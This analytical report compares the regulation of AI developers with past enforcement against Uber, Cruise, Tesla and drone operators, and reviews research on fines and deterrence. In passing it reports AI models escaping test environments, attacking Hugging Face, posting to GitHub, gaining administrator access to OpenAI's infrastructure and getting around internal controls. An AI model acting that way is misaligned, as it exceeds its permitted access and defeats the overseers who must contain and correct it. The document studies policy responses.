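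The content of the request somewhat supports the view that OpenAI was sincere. OpenAI asked for something specific that would have covered its own accident, whereas a company interested only in appearances could have just called for "sensible regulation". Calvin, who had criticised OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex, welcomed the request because the idea that a model can be dangerous before release is still new to policymakers.

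By then OpenAI had also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and it was still holding back its largest planned training run. The pause is better evidence of concern than the LinkedIn post that set out OpenAI's proposal, because it delayed the company's own work. But the pause may have been unavoidable, since OpenAI had just lost control of its models.

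Other facts fit the strategic reading better. The request came in the last days of California's legislative session, when Politico doubted there was time to pass the amendment. It also came 18 days after Hugging Face's chief executive called for mandatory disclosure. OpenAI did not say whether it would monitor models during training if the amendment failed, although it could do so without a law.

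The proposed definition was also narrow, covering conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. That describes the Hugging Face attack, but apparently not a second case that OpenAI disclosed in July, in which a model escaped its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. It also doesn't seem to cover the attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure described in Bonta's complaint, in which agents gained administrator-level access. OpenAI separately asked for stronger protection against models that get around internal controls.

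If Bonta's account of the subpoenas is accurate, OpenAI was withholding details of its incidents from the state within months of asking for a law on such incidents. That counts against the view that its request was sincere, but less than it might seem, because lawyers for a company facing inquiries in several states will advise it to hand over as little as possible, whatever its policy staff believe.

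The two motives are compatible, and the evidence suggests some of each. OpenAI probably did want such a rule, especially one that also applied to its competitors. A Google DeepMind employee who spoke to Dixit, and who took the escapes as a genuine warning, doubted that xAI would ever slow down voluntarily. Lawmakers can judge the proposal without settling OpenAI's motives, but those motives are a reason to check whether the proposal's definition leaves out incidents that OpenAI would rather not report.

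### New York, Illinois and a draft federal bill

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires large developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, a fifth of the time California allows. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and the state has already opened registration for the companies it covers.

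A shorter deadline matters only for incidents that a developer has to report. Under California's definitions, OpenAI would have had no incident in July that it clearly had to report, whether the deadline was 15 days or three. The effect of New York's deadline therefore depends on how broadly the state's officials and courts interpret which incidents must be reported.

Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits, which begin in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits could help with disputes like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, in which outsiders had only the system card. An auditor with access to OpenAI's tests could examine the evidence on autonomy and ask what the framework's wording meant. But an annual audit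 may come months after a release, and its value will depend on how independent the auditors are of the companies they examine.

The Next Web reports that OpenAI backed both laws. The company calls its strategy "reverse federalism", in which states adopt compatible rules that eventually become a national standard. Calvin said this sounded like normal federalism to him.

Congress could replace much of this. On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already under consideration, according to the Next Web article *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Under the draft, outside evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by proving to a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

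Supporters of the court requirement can argue that an official should not be able to take a product used by millions off the market on suspicion alone. The case against it is that it slows officials down. California's vehicle regulator could stop Uber's cars in a week because it did not need a judge's permission. The Hugging Face attack lasted about two and a half days, and since it hurt nobody, officials probably could not have used it to prove an imminent catastrophe.

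Critics also objected that the draft would override some state laws. SB 53 would be one of them, because it does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. Anthropic had supported SB 53 in 2025 while several industry groups opposed it, according to a California State Assembly analysis of the bill, so backing a federal measure that displaced it would have been a considerable reversal. Anthropic said that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite the provision. The wording may have been a drafting mistake, or Anthropic may have been retreating from a provision that had attracted more attention than it expected. The rewritten clause will be better evidence of which explanation is right.

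## How the cases compare

The table lists the main cases in which a company broke a rule or a promise, or relied on an interpretation of one that officials or critics disputed. Nobody has established a breach by Zoox, by Tesla with its Cybercab or by OpenAI with GPT-5.3-Codex. The gains listed are inferences, because few of the companies explained why they took the risk. A dash means no clear change in the law followed.

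| Case | Rule | Sanction available | Likely gain | Regulator's first act | Result for the company | Change in the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pirker's drone, 2011 | Ban on careless or reckless flying | Fine ($10,000 sought) | One client's fee | After 6 months | Paid $1,100 | Ruling that drones are aircraft |
| SkyPan's drones, 2012–14 | General aircraft rules | Fine ($1.9 million sought) | Fees for 65 flights | 10 months after the last flight | Paid $200,000 | — |
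| Uber in Portland, 2014 | Taxi permits | Civil penalties, fines on drivers, court order | A new market and a new law | After 3 days | Stopped after 16 days, licensed after 20 weeks | Ride-hailing legalised, taxi cap dropped |
| Otto in Nevada, 2016 | Test permit | None | Publicity | Warning before the drive | No penalty | Small fines, looser test rules |
| comma.ai, 2016 | Federal vehicle safety law | Up to $21,000 a day for not answering | Sales of a $1,000 kit | Before any sale | Cancelled the kit | — |
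| Uber in San Francisco, 2016 | $150 test permit | Revoked registrations, injunction | Secrecy or a precedent | Within hours | Off the road in a week, took a permit in March | — |
| Tesla's product names in California, from 2014 | Advertising law | Suspended licences | Car sales | After several years | Changed the names, paid nothing | — |
| Zoox, 2022 | Federal vehicle standards | Fine, recall | No wait for an exemption | Within 3 months | No fine, paid rides after 4 years | Easier exemptions |
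| Cruise, 2023 | Honest crash reports, safe operation | Suspended permits, fines | Less scrutiny | After 22 days | Driverless service ended, $2.1 million in fines | — |
| Late or missing AI documents, 2025 | Voluntary promises | None | Earlier or easier launches | None | Criticism | Similar duties in California from 2026 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, 2026 | OpenAI's own safety framework, under SB 53 | Up to $1 million per violation | Earlier launch | None announced in 10 months | No penalty | — |
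| Tesla's Cybercab, 2026 | Federal vehicle standards | Fine, recall | Large-scale production before new rules | Same day as paid rides | Still carrying passengers | New standards proposed |

A fast response did not determine the outcome by itself. Portland acted against Uber within three days, but Uber still got the law it wanted. California's DMV took 22 days to act against Cruise, whose driverless service never returned. Four other features might explain the results better: whether a sanction came quickly, whether users would miss the service, whether someone was injured, and whether the company could go elsewhere.

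### Quick sanctions

Otto broke a rule that carried no penalty, as did the AI developers whose documents were late or missing in 2025. Companies that faced a quick sanction, such as Uber in San Francisco and comma.ai, usually backed down.

Tesla's product names fit this explanation badly. The DMV could have acted against Tesla's licences at any time, but it let Tesla keep using the names for years. Arizona's governor likewise had the power to suspend Uber's tests but used it only after a death. Portland fits badly for a different reason. The city had sanctions and used them at once, but they were small compared with the potential gain from breaking the rules.

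Whether a company can keep operating while it argues explains the outcomes better. Uber's test cars in San Francisco had to stay parked, as did Cruise's driverless ones. Uber in London and Tesla in California kept operating, and Tesla is still running Cybercabs during the audit. Companies gave in or gave up when the product had to stop, while those that kept operating gained time, and sometimes a better law arrived in the meantime.

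comma.ai is an exception, since it was still free to sell its kit when it withdrew. There is also a more general reason for caution. Anyone who adjusts an explanation after reading a dozen cases can make it fit most of them, so the fit is only weak evidence that the explanation is right.

### Popular services

Uber's users helped it in Virginia and New York by emailing officials who answered to voters. But Cruise lost its permits even though it had paying customers in San Francisco, and Otto went unpunished without having any customers. Austin's voters sided with their council against Uber and Lyft, although the Texas legislature overruled them a year later.

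Popularity explains changes in the law better than it explains penalties. Uber's popularity helped it when elected politicians made the decision, but did little for it before a Frankfurt court. Whether users would notice the sanction also matters. OpenAI's products are very popular, but California has sued the company to change how it tests its models, and few users would write to a politician about that.

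### Injuries

Arizona suspended Uber's tests eight days after Elaine Herzberg's death, and Cruise lost its permits after its car dragged a pedestrian. But regulators have acted even when nobody had been hurt, as they did against Pirker, comma.ai and, in San Francisco, Uber. The attorneys general of 15 states also wrote to OpenAI about a break-in that injured no one.

An injury is not enough to make regulators act, either. Walter Huang died in 2018 while using Autopilot, but Tesla kept using that name in its California marketing until 2026. Arizona still had the same testing rules twenty months after Herzberg's death. Injury seems to matter most in places that chose not to regulate in advance, because officials there can't cite a missing permit. In Cruise's case, the effect of the injury is hard to separate from that of the company's misleading account, since the DMV cited both.

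### Moving elsewhere

Uber took its cars to Arizona the day after California revoked their registrations, and Amazon tested its drones abroad while it waited for the FAA. Pirker and SkyPan had only one national regulator and flew without its permission. Uber could not sell rides in Portland from another city, and it launched there illegally. Cruise had other states to go to, but it stopped everywhere.

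Most companies also had little interest in leaving California, and Uber soon returned to get a permit. The threat of leaving had more influence on the rules, as it did in Nevada in 2017.

### Two audiences

Several companies told the public that their product drove itself but told the regulator that it did not.

| Product | To the public | To the regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Otto's truck in Nevada | A film with an empty driver's seat | An engineer was monitoring it |
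| Otto's truck in California | It drives itself some of the time | It cannot drive itself in the state |
| Uber's Volvos in San Francisco | "Self-driving" cars | Cars that need constant monitoring |
| Tesla's Model X, 2016 | A driver "only there for legal reasons" | 182 takeovers in 550 test miles |
| Tesla's Bay Area service | Robotaxis | A charter service with human drivers |

Customers and investors pay for autonomy, but the law attaches duties to it, so companies have an incentive to call a product autonomous in advertisements and describe it to regulators as not autonomous. Both descriptions can be literally true, because "autonomous" is defined in statutes but not in advertisements. Zoox had the same incentive with the word "car", and told the public that its vehicle wasn't a car while certifying it as one. OpenAI did something similar with the autonomy of GPT-5.3-Codex, though it took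 both positions in public.

What a company stood to lose by making a statement is a better guide to the statement's honesty than whether it was made to officials. Tesla's count of takeovers made its software look bad, so it deserved more trust than the caption on the film. Otto's assurance to California's DMV deserved less trust because it kept the company's trucks legal.

Regulators can also hold a company to its advertising, as the DMV did with Uber's launch announcement but not with Otto.

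The pattern is common but has exceptions. Jeff Bezos told a television audience that drone delivery had to wait for the FAA, and the public can read the same Waymo takeover and crash reports that officials read.

### The cases nobody wrote about

All these cases are famous because something dramatic happened. Suppose 100 companies break a permit rule, and ten prosper while 90 fail. If journalists and law professors write about eight of the successes and four of the failures, a reader of those 12 cases will conclude that breaking the rule works two times in three, when it works one time in ten.

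The error could also be in the opposite direction. Lawsuits and fines leave records, but a small company that breaks a rule unnoticed does not. Neither does a company that drops its plans after a letter from a regulator, which is what successful deterrence usually looks like.

The table of breaches also omits companies that complied. Daimler got a Nevada licence for its self-driving truck a year before Otto ignored the requirement, and few people remember it. The table cannot show whether breaking the rule helped Otto, because that would require comparing Otto with many companies like Daimler.

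### Fines at paper mills

Research on pollution comes much closer to a fair sample. *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) covers 217 large American pulp and paper mills from 1988 to 1996. Mills had to report their discharges every month whether or not they had stayed within their limits, so the data include the 118 mills that never reported a violation. The 23 authorities in the sample recorded 423 violations and imposed only 24 fines, which averaged $48,000 each, or about $2,700 per recorded violation.

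Shimshack and Ward estimated how a regulator's fine against one mill changed the likelihood that each mill in the state would break its limits. One fine cut violations across the state by about two-thirds in the following year, and other mills responded almost as strongly as the fined mill. In the second year the reduction was roughly 27%, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

Mills committed fewer violations after a neighbouring mill was fined, which is close to what the chain-store model predicts. A neighbour's fine costs a mill nothing, so the mill must be responding to what it has learned about the regulator. Whether the regulator imposed a fine mattered much more than the size of the fine, since a 10% larger fine was associated with only about 1% fewer violations. Formal notices and orders without a fine had no detectable effect.

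Regulators impose fines after bad spells, which end by themselves, but most of that recovery should have happened before the fine. Shimshack and Ward found that runs of violations died out within about four months, while fines arrived on average more than five months after the violation. There are also reasons to doubt that mills, which report their own discharges, started to lie after seeing a neighbour punished. They reported about the same compliance with an inspector present as without one, and an employee who misreports can go to prison.

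*The effectiveness of environmental monitoring and enforcement* (Gray and Shimshack, 2011) reviews the wider evidence, most of it American, and reaches the same conclusion, that enforcement reduces later violations both at the company concerned and at others. A later review, *The Economics of Environmental Monitoring and Enforcement* (Shimshack, 2014), describes environmental laws without enforcement as "largely nonbinding guidance".

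Research on corporate crime in general is less encouraging. *Corporate crime deterrence*, a summary of a 2014 review on the US Justice Department's CrimeSolutions site, rates deterrence strategies as ineffective. The review pooled five studies of laws, 18 of regulatory policies and 10 of punitive sanctions, and found no significant effect on companies' offending in any group. *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, 2016), a meta-analysis of 58 studies, found that regulatory policy was the only single measure with a significant effect on companies, though the effect was inconsistent. Studies of several measures used together found consistent deterrence.

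Part of the disagreement may come from the method. The studies in the 2014 review compared companies at one point in time. Regulators punish the worst offenders, so punished companies can look worse than others even if punishment works. In Shimshack and Ward's data, for example, mills that had received a formal notice at first seemed more likely to break their limits in the following year, but this result was no longer significant after they corrected for such differences between mills.

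Publicity can sometimes deter violations, as a fine does. The American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020) describes economist Matthew Johnson's study of the federal workplace-safety agency, which issues a press release when a penalty exceeds a cutoff of $40,000 to $45,000. After a press release, other workplaces within about three miles had 73% fewer violations, and Johnson estimated that one release deterred as many violations as 210 inspections. But the improvement occurred only where unions were strong. Bad publicity apparently worked because workers could use it in bargaining, so it may do little where nobody has such leverage over the company.

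### When a fine becomes a price

*A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) is the best-known study of a fine that backfired. It covers ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, over 20 weeks in 1998. Parents were supposed to collect their children by four o'clock, but some came late. After four weeks, six centres chosen at random introduced a fine of 10 shekels, then about $2.70, for each child collected at least ten minutes late. The other four centres introduced no fine.

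Late arrivals at the six centres rose from an average of 8 a week per centre to about 16 while the fine was in force. The centres dropped the fine after week 16, and the average over the last four weeks was about 19. At the other four centres, the average gradually fell from 10 to about 8.

The title suggests that parents came to see lateness as a service they could buy. Gneezy and Rustichini put more weight on what parents learned from the fine. The contract had not specified what would happen to parents who came late, so they may have feared something serious, such as losing their place. After the notice went up, they had reason to believe that 10 shekels was the worst that could happen. Parents tested this over the next few weeks, saw no other reaction, and came late more often. Cancelling the fine did not restore the old uncertainty.

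The Haifa result does not hold everywhere. Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d’une sanction*, studied the French town of Asnières-sur-Seine, which introduced a late-collection fine at its 32 children's centres in January 2013. Late arrivals fell from about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 a month in 2013. The town had first consulted parents and justified the fine by the trouble lateness caused staff. The fine rose with the delay and with the parents' income, and the town could exclude a child as a last resort. Because the town did all this at once, the comparison cannot show which part mattered. In online experiments modelled on the Haifa study, people also said a fine would make them less likely to be late, though what people say in a survey may differ from what they do.

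Gneezy and Rustichini thought a very large fine would probably have stopped the lateness. Their explanation applies when people had feared something worse, the fine is small, and nothing else seems likely to follow. The last condition did not hold in Asnières, where exclusion was possible. A cap on fines may work like the notice in Haifa if companies believe it is the worst they can face. OpenAI has reason to doubt that, since California sued it over its escaped models under older laws that SB 53 left in place.

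### Fines and revenue

The largest fine for one violation of SB 53 is $1 million, and the European Union can fine a large developer up to 3% of its annual turnover. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). Anthropic's was $81 billion, according to Ehsan's *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run* (2026).

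| | OpenAI, $50 billion a year | Anthropic, $81 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million as a share of revenue | 0.002% | 0.001% |
| Time taken to earn $1 million | 11 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 3% of revenue | $1.5 billion | $2.4 billion |
| Time taken to earn 3% | 11 days | 11 days |

The two revenue figures are not quite comparable. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) explains that if a customer pays $100 for Anthropic's models through a cloud provider, Anthropic can record the full $100 and list the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. An earlier figure of $70 billion for OpenAI was an attempt to count its sales Anthropic's way. A company's accounting method can therefore change the maximum fine by hundreds of millions of dollars.

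The choice of year matters even more. The EU's AI Act sets the cap by turnover in the preceding financial year, and Anthropic's 2025 revenue was nearly $4.6 billion, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026). Three per cent of that is about $138 million, or 15 hours of revenue at the current rate. But *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, including $11.5 billion in a single quarter. If the last two quarters only match that one, the cap based on 2026 revenue will be about $1.2 billion. A Commission investigation opened this winter would probably end late enough for the higher cap to apply.

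A fine's share of revenue shows whether a company would notice it, but whether it deters the company depends on how it compares with the gain from the breach. In *Do mandatory minimum penalties and penalty relief work?*, Treves, Lin and colleagues (2025) examined a Californian law that requires a penalty of at least $3,000 for certain violations by wastewater plants. The penalties were associated with fewer violations that cost little to avoid, such as late reports. But for many pollutants, meeting the limits cost far more than the penalty.

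Publishing a risk summary on time probably costs a developer far less than $1 million, California's largest fine for a single violation, so the fine could be large enough to make developers publish on time. It may be too small to make them delay a model. If a week's delay cost OpenAI 1% of that week's revenue, the company would lose about $9.6 million, nearly ten times the maximum fine.
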